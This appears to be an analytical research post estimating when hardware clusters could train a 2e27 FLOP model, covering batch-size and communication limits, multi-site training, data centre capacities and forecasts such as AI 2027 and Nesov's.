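Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, give a reason to doubt that batches can keep growing. They took checkpoints of two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes to find the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the loss. This batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both models. If it stayed at that level in a run of 200 trillion tokens, the run would take 12 million steps. That is 138 days even at 1 second per step, so 200,000 B200-class chips could finish in 116 days only with faster steps or wasted computation.

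But the models in this experiment had a training budget of only about 600 billion tokens, for which the square-root rule predicts a similar critical size of 19 million. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether the levelling-off is compatible with the rule. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with batches of up to 63 million, so batches much larger than 17 million can produce a good model, although DeepSeek may have accepted some waste. A batch of 100 million tokens for over ten times as much text seems reasonable on this evidence, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

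Because the critical batch size is small at first, developers often begin with small batches and increase them. Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model this way and reached a slightly lower loss with 43% fewer steps. This also suits a developer who adds chips during the run, since the cluster can grow with the batch.

### How fast can a step be?

In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) simulate how far engineers can divide the work of a training step among chips. Whether they split the batch, the matrices, the layers or the experts, the chips have to exchange data. With the batch and model fixed, doubling the number of chips halves the arithmetic per chip but cuts the data each chip must receive by less than half. Beyond some number of chips, receiving the data takes longer than doing the arithmetic.

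Dividing the work into smaller pieces can also leave a chip's arithmetic units idle while data moves to or from its own memory. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications with 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory, so a matrix multiplication needs dimensions of about 900 in each direction to keep the chip busy.

For three-month runs on H100s in eight-chip servers, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that efficiency starts to fall at about 2e28 FLOP for dense models and 7e28 for sparse ones. They define this as the point where utilisation drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. A three-month run of 2e27 FLOP is therefore well below both thresholds.

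Their simplified equations also allow an estimate for shorter runs. The largest efficient run is proportional to

(batch size × training time / number of layers)²

The square arises because a bigger compute budget goes partly into a larger model and partly into more tokens. With a fixed batch size, a run with 100 times the compute has only 10 times as many steps. Conversely, a run with a tenth of the compute can be about 3.2 times as short before it reaches the same limit. Applied to the simulated three-month limits, this gives rough minimum times for an efficient run of 2e27 FLOP:

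| H100 hardware | Three-month limit, dense | Shortest 2e27 run, dense | Three-month limit, sparse | Shortest 2e27 run, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip servers | 2e28 | 29 days | 7e28 | 15 days |
| Eight-chip servers, a tenth of the delay | 1e29 | 13 days | 7e28 | 15 days |
| All chips on the fastest links | 4e29 | 6 days | 7e29 | 5 days |
| Fastest links and a tenth of the delay | 5e31 | 14 hours | 1e32 | 10 hours |

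Finishing in 29 days at 40% utilisation would take 2 million H100s, which are as fast as 800,000 B200-class chips.

The third row shows why larger scale-up domains (groups of chips joined by the fastest links) help. With eight-chip servers, only eight chips can split a matrix without using the slower ordinary network. A larger domain lets more chips work on the same tokens, which speeds up each step without requiring a larger batch. In one version of the calculation, extending the fast links between H100 servers let about 20 times as many servers share a matrix. Nvidia's 72-chip racks should therefore allow shorter runs than those in the first row, but not as short as those in the third, which assumes fast links across the whole cluster.

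Even a tiny message takes time to send, and these delays set a minimum length for the run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication and its communication. With 100 blocks of layers and four multiplications in sequence per block, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips there are. Two million steps would take two hours. From these delays, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph get an upper limit of about 2e31 FLOP for a three-month run. In 2024, Epoch AI put the limit at 3e30 to 1e32. A developer who kept adding chips to shorten a 2e27 FLOP run would be using them inefficiently long before the run got close to its minimum length.

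The batch size is the weakest part of the estimate. The paper's main scenario assumes that the critical batch grows with the sixth root of training compute, and the simplified calculation uses a batch of 4 million tokens. If the critical batch grew with the cube root instead, as an earlier DeepSeek paper found, the three-month limit for dense models would rise from 2e28 to 3e33 FLOP. The results of Bergsma and colleagues and DeepSeek's 63-million-token batches suggest that the main scenario is too pessimistic about batch size. The simulation is optimistic in other respects because it leaves out failures and assumes that every expert gets an equal share of the tokens.

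A reasonable guess for the largest useful cluster is about a million B200-class chips, or 2.5 million H100s. With 100 million tokens per batch, this cluster would have to complete a step every second to finish in 23 days. No developer has published a run that processes batches this large that quickly, so the true maximum could be several times higher or lower. Failures would also be an obstacle, since a million chips would have an interruption about every three minutes at the rate seen in Llama 3's training.

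### Training across several sites

A developer without enough power in one place can divide the run between data centres. The usual method is again data parallelism, with at least one complete copy of the model at each site. The training text can be copied to each site in advance, so the sites mainly have to exchange gradients at each step. In a mixture-of-experts model, these include the gradients of every expert, because different tokens in the batch use different experts. The model in the worked example has about 13 trillion parameters in total, so its gradients take up about 210 terabits at 16 bits each.

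Epoch AI analysed a much larger case, a 10 GW cluster spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Its 51,000 GB200 NVL72 racks hold about 3.7 million chips, with a combined FP8 peak of 2e22 FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, they would do 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days. Epoch's hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and is trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the run would take 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.

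A 4,800 km ring of optical fibre would connect the sites. Each site would add its own gradients to those arriving from its neighbours and pass the sums on, until every site had the total. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre, and sending the gradients at 6 petabits per second would take another 190 milliseconds. The exchange would therefore add less than 5% to the duration of each step, even if the chips sat idle during it.

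A link of 6 petabits per second has 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable across the Atlantic. Epoch still estimates that the network would cost only $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the racks. The bigger drawbacks are permits in many states, more complicated software and more links that can fail. Epoch therefore expects companies to prefer large single campuses and to spread out only when they can't get enough power in one place.

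A run of 2e27 FLOP would need far less. Epoch's smallest site has 300 MW, enough for about 110,000 chips, so two sites of that size could hold the baseline cluster of 200,000. With 5-second steps, a link of about 1 petabit per second would keep the exchange below 5% of the step time, even over the full 4,800 km.

Using all 23 sites would shorten the run much less than you would expect from their speed. They have the raw capacity to do 2e27 FLOP in 4 days at Epoch's FP8 speed, or in about 6 days at 40% utilisation in BF16. But finishing 2 million steps in 4 days would leave only 0.17 seconds per step. Exchanging the gradients would take 0.06 seconds of that, and each batch would have only 27 tokens per chip. If the shortest possible step were 1 second, the run would last 23 days and the chips would be idle most of the time.

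Larger batches would help only partly. With 350 million tokens per batch, each step could take 0.6 seconds, but training would need twice the minimum number of tokens. Epoch's example uses the cluster more efficiently because each step involves 28 times as much computation as a step of the 2e27 FLOP run. The whole run needs 25 times as much computation but takes slightly fewer steps.

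## Which real clusters could do it, and has anyone done it?

No developer has confirmed a training run of 2e27 FLOP. Since mid-2025, the largest data centres have had enough chips to finish one within nine months, and the training compute of the biggest 2026 models may have been within a factor of two or three of that figure.

### The largest single sites

Epoch AI keeps a dated list of large data centres and their computing capacity, which it estimates from satellite images, the cooling equipment on site and company disclosures. The table shows the sites that have held the record for capacity since September 2024, and OpenAI's Abilene site, which has never held it. The figures in the last column are for a single BF16 run that uses every chip at 40% utilisation, with no failures.

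| Date | Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Days for 2e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 | 579 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 | 289 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 | 193 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 | 156 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 | 123 |
| December 2025 | Abilene (not a record) | Oracle | 250,000 | 231 |
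| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 | 118 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 | 84 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 | 76 |
| May 2026 | Abilene (not a record) | Oracle | 510,000 | 113 |
| August 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 | 52 |

A nine-month run needs about 211,000 H100-equivalents. The first site to pass this level was New Carlisle, a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. In June 2025 it could have finished the run in 6.3 months, or in 7.5 months at 85% goodput. Colossus 1, xAI's cluster in Memphis, fell just short in February 2025, when it would have taken 9.5 months. Its exact size is unclear because xAI's *Our gigafactory* gives both 200,000 and 180,000 H100s for what seems to be the same cluster. With 180,000, the run would take 10.6 months.

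In FP8, Colossus 1 would have come first. Its 200,000 H100s could finish the run in 5.5 months at 35% utilisation. There is also better evidence that it could train one model on all its chips. xAI describes it as a single interconnected cluster, and OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* calls it the largest one in full operation at the time, excluding Google, which trains across several data centres. New Carlisle's 300,000 H100-equivalents were about 460,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, roughly four times as many as OpenAI reports for its largest run.

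OODA Loop reports about 200,000 H100s and H200s at Colossus 1, plus about 30,000 "GB200 NVL72", which must mean chips, not racks. Together these make 275,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 280,000 Epoch lists for July 2025.

Epoch calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit speeds, while the times in the table are for BF16. This makes little difference for most of these sites, because Blackwell and Trainium2 chips convert to almost the same number of H100s in either format. New Carlisle could be an exception if Amazon has started installing Trainium3s there, since these are relatively slow in BF16. If everything Amazon added between December 2025 and March 2026 were Trainium3s, the run there would take nearly 100 days instead of 84.

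The largest site is now Colossus 2, also in Memphis. Its chips belong to SpaceXAI, as xAI has been called since it became part of SpaceX. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in August that the site had 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 445,000 Nvidia B200s and B300s, more than twice the 200,000 chips in the baseline cluster. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), SpaceXAI is aiming for around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which would cut the run to 41 days.

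### How fast the record grows

The record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months, so the time the largest site needs for 2e27 FLOP halves at the same rate. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing speed per watt at the record sites therefore rises about 1.4-fold each year.

Rankings by power and by computing speed can therefore differ. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle first in November 2026, with 1,037 MW for its computing equipment, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW and Abilene with 824 MW. But New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips deliver about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Colossus 2 gets nearly 1,200. Epoch still called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data centre that month.

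Abilene's power also gives an estimate of its chip count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows about 2.1 kW for each GB200 chip, including its share of the other computing equipment. At that rate, 824 MW supports about 394,000 chips, or 1.0 million H100-equivalents, which could finish the run in 58 days. That count is close to the 400,000 "GB200 chips" Oracle was reported to be buying, which suggests the report meant single Blackwell chips, not two-chip modules.

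A table of single sites understates what Google can do. Its largest site in Epoch's June 2026 list, in Pryor, Oklahoma, has 310,000 H100-equivalents and would take 187 days to finish the run. Google also has four sites within about 100 km of each other around Omaha and Lincoln, Nebraska, with about 510,000 H100-equivalents in total. If Google trained one model across all four, it could finish in 113 days. It has already trained Gemini 2.5 across more than one site, on a smaller scale.

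Chinese sites are much smaller. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, so it would need about two years for the run. Alibaba's Zhangbei site, with 130,000 H100-equivalents, would need 445 days.

Epoch's database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. It could be missing a large site, but one bigger than Colossus 2 would be hard to overlook in satellite images.

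### A check using GPT-4-sized runs

*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates that Fairwater Atlanta could repeat the original GPT-4's training run 23 times a month, or around 70 times in the 90 to 100 days that the original run took. A 2e27 FLOP run needs about 95 times as much compute as GPT-4's, so it would take Fairwater Atlanta 4.1 months.

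The table gives 156 days, or 5.1 months, for the same site. The gap probably isn't due to Lee using 16-bit speeds while the H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speeds, because the conversion is the same for Hopper and Blackwell chips. With 370,000 H100-equivalents, 23 runs a month would require 50% utilisation instead of 40%. A higher estimate of the site's size at the time would also close the gap. The two methods agree to within about 25%.

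In December 2025, Lee expected Colossus 2 to more than double Fairwater Atlanta's number by the end of 2026. By August, Colossus 2 had three times as many H100-equivalents as Atlanta. His forecast for Fairwater Wisconsin now looks much too high. He expected the site to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, enough to do 2e27 FLOP in about 13 days. Epoch's June 2026 list shows only 890,000 H100-equivalents there in February 2027 and no later expansion, so the run would take 65 days.

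Counting small runs also overstates what a site can do with a large one. Ninety-five separate GPT-4-sized runs don't need to exchange data with each other, and a failure in one doesn't stop the rest. In a single run of 2e27 FLOP, chips across the site have to exchange data, and one failure can stop the whole run.

### Why capacity is not a run

Few companies could give a whole site to one model for months. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor already share Colossus 2, the largest site in the world, so no single developer can use all of it. SpaceXAI has rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

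Developers also need chips to serve their users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving and research, which includes training. In 2024, research had the larger share.

Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers. When the two companies listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, MiniMax disclosed $141 million of research compute spending over a one-year period, and Z.ai disclosed $216 million. Denain and Wu compared each figure with the estimated cost of training the models that company released in the year starting one quarter later.

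MiniMax's share depends heavily on the cost of training its video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research behind Hailuo from the total. All three shares are probably between a tenth and a quarter. They are similar for companies of such different sizes, but three is a small sample.

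These are shares of spending, not FLOP. A dollar spent on a final run buys more FLOP than one spent on other research, because chips often sit idle between experiments or while researchers fix a failed job. If OpenAI's other research ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 18% of its research FLOP.

Epoch's newest estimates of each developer's total compute are for December 2025. The last two columns show how long the whole fleet would need for 2e27 FLOP, and how much of it a four-month run would occupy:

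| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval | Days with the whole fleet | Share needed for four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 33 | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 37 | 30% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 49 | 40% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 58 | 48% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 94 | 77% |

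The estimate for OpenAI is among the better ones. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 GW of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch converted this to chips using Nvidia's sales of each type. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave a very close result, 1.64 million. For Anthropic, Epoch started from 1.4 GW, a figure in a leaked memo from OpenAI to its investors. OpenAI is a competitor, so it may not be a neutral source. Google and Meta own far more chips than the table shows, but it is unclear how many their AI laboratories get.

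At the end of 2025, a four-month BF16 run would have taken over a quarter of OpenAI's chips, or more than half of those it used for research. All five developers had the hardware, but the run would have displaced a lot of other work. If OpenAI had kept its final runs at 9.6% of research compute, its late-2025 fleet would have done only about 1e27 FLOP of final training in a year, spread across all the models it released.

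OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If it quadruples again in 2026, it will reach about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. A four-month 2e27 FLOP run would then occupy 7% of the fleet.

OpenAI's spending leads to a similar conclusion. The run's rental cost of about $3.5 billion would have been 70% of OpenAI's research compute budget in 2024 and almost 40% in 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research, the run would take 14% of the research budget in BF16, or about 8% in FP8. 2026 is therefore the first year in which a run of this size would fit OpenAI's usual pattern of spending.

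### The largest runs with published estimates

The largest entry in Epoch AI's list of big training runs is still Grok-3, at 4.6e26 FLOP, which is less than a quarter of 2e27. Epoch labels the figure "high-precision", and the dates are consistent with it. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need 133 days for that much computation, and xAI had that many from September 2024 until it released the model in February 2025. Epoch has also estimated that xAI's next model, Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP, a quarter of 2e27.

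The list dates from 2025, so it can't show whether anyone has done a larger run since. Epoch's methods have also become harder to apply. When a developer keeps both its hardware and its data secret, Epoch estimates the compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6e24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0e24. Epoch does not use it for reasoning models, because they also score better when they spend more computation on each answer. Its list therefore has no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of the leading models released since then are also reasoning models.

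OpenAI could have come close to this scale in 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the growth in compute across earlier GPT models, but OpenAI chose a smaller run.

### Claude Mythos 5

Nesov guesses that Anthropic used about 1.3e27 FLOP to pretrain Claude Mythos 5, which it released in 2026, and that OpenAI may have used as much for GPT-5.5. Neither company has confirmed this. If he is right, pretraining Mythos 5 took about two thirds of the compute of a 2e27 FLOP run.

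The guess is based entirely on hardware. Nesov assumes that each leading company had 1 to 2 GW of its own computing capacity at the end of 2025 and used about 300 MW of it for pretraining. That is enough power for 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium2s. Running either set of chips for three months in FP8 at 40% utilisation would give 1.3e27 FLOP.

Anthropic had enough chips. Epoch estimates that New Carlisle held about 700,000 Trainium2s at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as Nesov's estimate requires. But all his other inputs could easily be wrong. If Anthropic trained in BF16, the same run would total only about 6e26 FLOP, and doubling either the number of chips or the training time doubles the total.

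Nesov also guesses that Mythos 5 probably used no more than four times the pretraining compute of Claude Opus 4. Epoch estimates that Opus 4 used 1.5e26 FLOP, with a likely range of 5e25 to 2e26, so even the top of that range would put Mythos 5 at no more than 8e26. Epoch calls its figure speculative, so this is weak evidence against the 1.3e27 estimate for Mythos 5, but it shows that the estimate could be off by a factor of two or more.

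### GPT-6 Astra

More is known publicly about the hardware behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI said Astra was its largest training run ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said it was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, but he would not discuss the model's architecture.

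Coverage of Astra has also confused chips with racks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI trained it on "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72". He must have meant chips, because 100,000 racks would need about 17 times Abilene's power, but PC Gamer took him to mean server racks in *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

OpenAI has not published the run's length, number format or total FLOP, and no outside estimate of the total seems to exist. With 100,000 Blackwell chips, the training-time formula gives these totals:

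| Length of the run | BF16 at 40% utilisation | FP8 at 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 5.2e26 | 9.1e26 |
| 90 days | 7.8e26 | 1.4e27 |
| 120 days | 1.0e27 | 1.8e27 |
| 180 days | 1.6e27 | 2.7e27 |

On these assumptions, Astra reached 2e27 FLOP only if the run lasted at least 132 days in FP8 or 231 days in BF16. Abilene is the only Stargate site in Texas that Epoch lists as having chips in operation by then, so its construction dates limit how long the run could have been. Epoch estimates that Abilene had about 100,000 Blackwell chips from late December 2025 and about 200,000 from late May 2026. OpenAI released Astra 253 days after the December date, having delayed the release for extra safety tests. A 231-day BF16 run is very unlikely because it would have left only three weeks for everything else, but a 132-day FP8 run would have fitted easily.

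A run of three to four months would have used between 0.8e27 and 1.8e27 FLOP, depending on the format. This seems the most reasonable range for Astra, but the true figure could be higher, because "more than 100,000" chips could mean 110,000 or 150,000, and OpenAI could have added more after the May expansion. It could also be lower, because at the 18% utilisation that Reflection AI measured for Beam on similar chips, the BF16 totals would be less than half those in the table. Failures would lower them further.

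It is also unclear what OpenAI counts as part of the run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and Brockman said much of the compute went into safety and alignment. If the 100,000 GPUs spent part of the time on reinforcement learning, average utilisation was probably well below 40%. If OpenAI did the reinforcement learning elsewhere, the total for the finished model could be higher than the table suggests.

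Astra probably at least used more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had predicted this in 2025 for whatever model became "GPT-6". Even 60 days of BF16 training on Astra's hardware would use more than the highest estimate for GPT-4.5, which is about 3e26 FLOP.

Huang also wrote that 400,000 GPUs would come online for OpenAI's next models. If these are Blackwell chips and OpenAI uses all of them for one run, it could reach 2e27 FLOP in 58 days with BF16 or 33 days with FP8.

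## How do these estimates enter forecasts of new models?

Forecasters use estimates of chip counts and run lengths to predict when larger models will appear. The chips first have to arrive at a site with enough power and cooling to run them. The developer then decides how many to use for one training run, and the run takes weeks or months. Post-training and safety tests follow, and then the developer decides whether to release the model. The arithmetic in the earlier sections covers only the length of the run. The other steps depend on construction schedules and company decisions, which are harder to predict.

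### A dated example

Suppose OpenAI had decided to pretrain a 2e27 FLOP model at Abilene as soon as the site had 200,000 Blackwell chips, which Epoch estimates was in late May 2026. The table gives an early, central and late guess for each step. The last column shows how far the release date moves between a step's early and late guesses if every other step keeps its central value.

| Step | Early | Central | Late | Effect on release date |
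|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 chips delivered | End of April 2026 | End of May | End of July | 3 months |
| Site powered and cluster working | At once | 1 month | 3 months | 3 months |
| Share of the site given to the run | 100% | 75% | 25% | 12 months |
| Length of the run on the whole site | 73 days | 120 days | 193 days | 5 months |
| Post-training and testing | 1 month | 3 months | 5 months | 4 months |
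| Decision to release | At once | 2 weeks | 2 months | 2 months |

With the central values, training starts at the end of June 2026 and runs for 160 days, until early December, on three quarters of the site. The model is released in late March 2027.

The range for delivery is narrow because the chips are already there. Forecasts made before construction were much further apart. In March 2025, Bloomberg reported a plan to put at most 128,000 chips in Abilene by the end of 2026. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov expected 400,000 to 500,000 chips during 2026. Epoch projects that the site will have enough power for about 394,000 in November 2026, which is much closer to Nesov's forecast than to the leaked plan.

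To estimate the length of the run, the early case assumes FP8 at 35% utilisation and 90% goodput, while the late case assumes BF16 at 30% utilisation and 80% goodput.

Two models suggest how long the later steps take. Grok-3's computation took 133 days, which leaves at most about five weeks for everything else between the date xAI had its 100,000 H100s and the release. For Astra, the time from having the chips to release was 253 days, so if the run took three to four months, more than four months went to preparation, post-training, testing and delay. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that Astra's cyber capabilities could reach the company's "critical" threshold. Testing may therefore take longer for more capable models.

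The share of the site given to the run adds the most uncertainty, although this depends on the range of shares considered. If the share is at least 50%, it changes the release date by only four months, which is less than the effect of the run's length. But a low share is plausible, because the same chips can serve users or run experiments. With less than about 44% of the site, the run would take longer than nine months, and OpenAI would probably train a smaller model or wait for more chips instead.

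### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean published the compute forecast for AI 2027 in April 2025. He expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or 2.25x a year. Better chips account for a factor of 1.35 and higher production for a factor of 1.65. He also expected the leading company's share of the stock to grow by about 1.5x a year, so that its computing power grows by 3.4x a year. He assumed that the company would use 40% of its chips for training until 2027.

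The scenario's second model, Agent-1, trains from July 2025 to February 2026 with 4e27 FLOP. Dean assumes 18 million H100-equivalents in the world, of which the company uses 9%, and gives 40% of those to training:

18 million × 9% × 40% = 648,000 H100-equivalents

There are 215 days from the start of July to the start of February. In that time, these chips would do 4.8e27 FLOP at 40% utilisation. At 30%, they would do 3.6e27, which rounds to Dean's figure.

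Dean uses both utilisations. A chart of the leading company's computing power assumes 40%, while his table of annual compute budgets assumes 30%. A footnote gives 35% for pretraining and 20% for post-training. In 2025 he splits training equally between the two, which gives an average of 27.5%, so the 30% may be a rounded average. Repeating the calculation for all five models, counting from the start of the first month to the start of the last, shows which figure fits:

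| Model | Training period | H100-equivalents used | FLOP at 40% | FLOP at 30% | Dean's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 240,000 | 1.8e27 | 1.3e27 | 1e27 |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 648,000 | 4.8e27 | 3.6e27 | 4e27 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 1,915,000 | 2.2e28 | 1.7e28 | 2e28 |
| Agent-3 | Mar – Aug 2027 | 2,304,000 | 1.2e28 | 0.9e28 | +1e28 |
| Agent-4 | Aug – Dec 2027 | 2,880,000 | 1.2e28 | 0.9e28 | +1e28 |

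All five results round to Dean's figures at 30%, but only the last three do at 40%. The plus signs presumably mark further training of an existing model, since Dean expects no large pretraining runs in 2027.

Agent-1's chips would pass 2e27 FLOP after 119 days, in late October 2025, at 30% utilisation, or in late September at 40%. In either case, the first finished model above 2e27 FLOP would still be Agent-1, in February 2026. If only pretraining counts, and it gets half of the chip time at Dean's 35% utilisation, Agent-1 reaches about 2.1e27 FLOP, so it would pass 2e27 just before the end.

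Dean's forecast of the company's total computing power was good. His inputs put it at 1.62 million H100-equivalents during Agent-1's training, close to Epoch's later estimate of 1.74 million for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

Dean's 40% share for a single model was much too high, at least if OpenAI is the leading company. Astra's roughly 100,000 Blackwell chips are equivalent to 250,000 H100s, about 14% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. With a 14% share, Dean's estimate for Agent-1 would have been about 1.3e27 FLOP, within the range of 0.8e27 to 1.8e27 estimated above for Astra. Astra also came out about seven months after Agent-1 was due to finish training.

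Part of the problem is that Dean's 40% covers all of the company's training runs, but he assigns all of it to one model in his table. The 40% may also be too high. He put research experiments at only 4% of the company's compute in 2024, whereas Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research spending that year. Dean did describe the usage shares as a best guess, whereas he called his forecasts of chip production and distribution "uncertain but informed".

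For 2027, he also assumed that a Rubin chip would reach 6e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, but Nvidia's figure is 4e15. The difference doesn't affect Agent-1, but a developer would need 50% more Rubin chips than he assumed to reach the same speed in BF16.

According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), progress has been about 70 to 90% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. If that applied to training runs, a model of Agent-1's size would have finished training between March and June 2026. No developer has confirmed using even half that much compute, and the best estimates for Astra are also below half. The size of training runs therefore seems to have fallen further behind the scenario than progress overall.

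### Nesov's revisions

Nesov works from individual training systems instead of the world's stock of chips. In early 2025, he thought a "GPT-5" of 2e27 FLOP was unlikely that year. He expected Abilene to have about 100,000 Blackwell chips in 2025, which would have needed 7.6 months for such a run.

Later that year, in *Slowdown After 2028*, he estimated that Abilene's 400,000 to 500,000 chips would be enough for about 4e27 FLOP in BF16 in 2026, assuming a 3.5-month run at 40% utilisation. In a separate exchange with Dean, he put the upper limit for late 2026 at 1e28 FLOP in BF16, which would take 2 GW of Blackwell chips. Dean replied that this matched his own chart, in which an early version of Agent-2 reaches 1e28 FLOP at that time.

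Nesov's 2026 estimates look much lower. They assume three months of pretraining in FP8 at 40% utilisation:

| Models of | Assumed pretraining system | FLOP in FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 32,000 H100s, 50 MW | 2e26 |
| 2025 | 100,000 H100s, 150 MW | 6e26 |
| 2026 | 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium2s, 300 MW | 1.3e27 |
| 2027 | Blackwell or Trainium2, 1 GW | 6e27 |
| 2028 | Blackwell, 3 GW | 2e28 |
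| 2029 | Rubin, 5 GW | 8e28 |
| 2030 | Rubin, 7 GW | 1e29 |
| 2031 | Feynman, the generation after Rubin, 11 GW | 2.2e29 |

The change of number format makes the revision look smaller than it is. In BF16, the hardware for 2026 models would do only about 6e26 FLOP in three months, compared with 3.5e27 for the 450,000 Blackwell chips in the earlier estimate. For the same format and run length, the new estimate for 2026 is therefore less than a fifth of the earlier one.

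Nesov still expects a system of about 1 GW to train one model, and the main change is that he dates the result a year later. The 2025 essay gives the capacity of the Abilene site in 2026. In the later series, the models of 2026 come from hardware in place at the end of 2025, and the 1 GW system trains the models of 2027. His example of that system is Abilene, with 400,000 chips (800,000 compute dies). In three months these chips do 6.3e27 FLOP in FP8, or 3.2e27 in BF16, which is close to the old estimate after allowing for the shorter run.

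This makes sense as a forecast of releases. If Abilene has about 394,000 chips in November 2026, a 3.5-month run starting then will end in late winter, and post-training will follow.

Nesov is more cautious than Dean about the share of a leading company's capacity that goes to a single run. He puts it at 15 to 30% for the 2026 models and between a quarter and a third in later years. His series passes 2e27 FLOP between the 2026 and 2027 models.

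### Extrapolating the trend

A simpler method is to extend the past growth of the largest runs without considering individual sites. In September 2025, Epoch AI put this growth at 5x a year. Growth at this rate from Grok-3, with 4.6e26 FLOP in February 2025, would bring the record to 2e27 FLOP in January 2026. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023 gives the same month. Starting from Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with slightly more compute than Grok-3, gives May 2026.

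The exact growth rate matters little over such a short period. At Dean's 3.4x a year, the line from Grok-3 reaches 2e27 in April 2026 instead of January. In a 2025 essay, Nesov gets 3.55x by comparing the speed of GPT-4's cluster in 2022 with that of the Abilene site planned for 2026. A commenter on the essay, evidently Dean, points out that multiplying chip efficiency, chip production and the share of chips in one run gives almost the same rate. The agreement is encouraging, though Nesov's rate depends on a site that was still under construction.

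The choice of models matters much more, because a forecaster who follows the best models instead of the largest gets a date almost two years later. Epoch also notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. If training compute grows 5x a year from that level, about 6e25 FLOP in September 2025, it reaches 2e27 FLOP only in November 2027.

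Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that the compute used in the largest training run grows by a median of 4.6x a year. Most of this growth comes from investment, which has grown by about 3x a year. Price-performance contributes 1.3x, and longer runs initially contribute about 1.13x. The number of models above 1e27 FLOP is projected to trail the number above 1e26 by about one year, and to exceed 100 by 2030.

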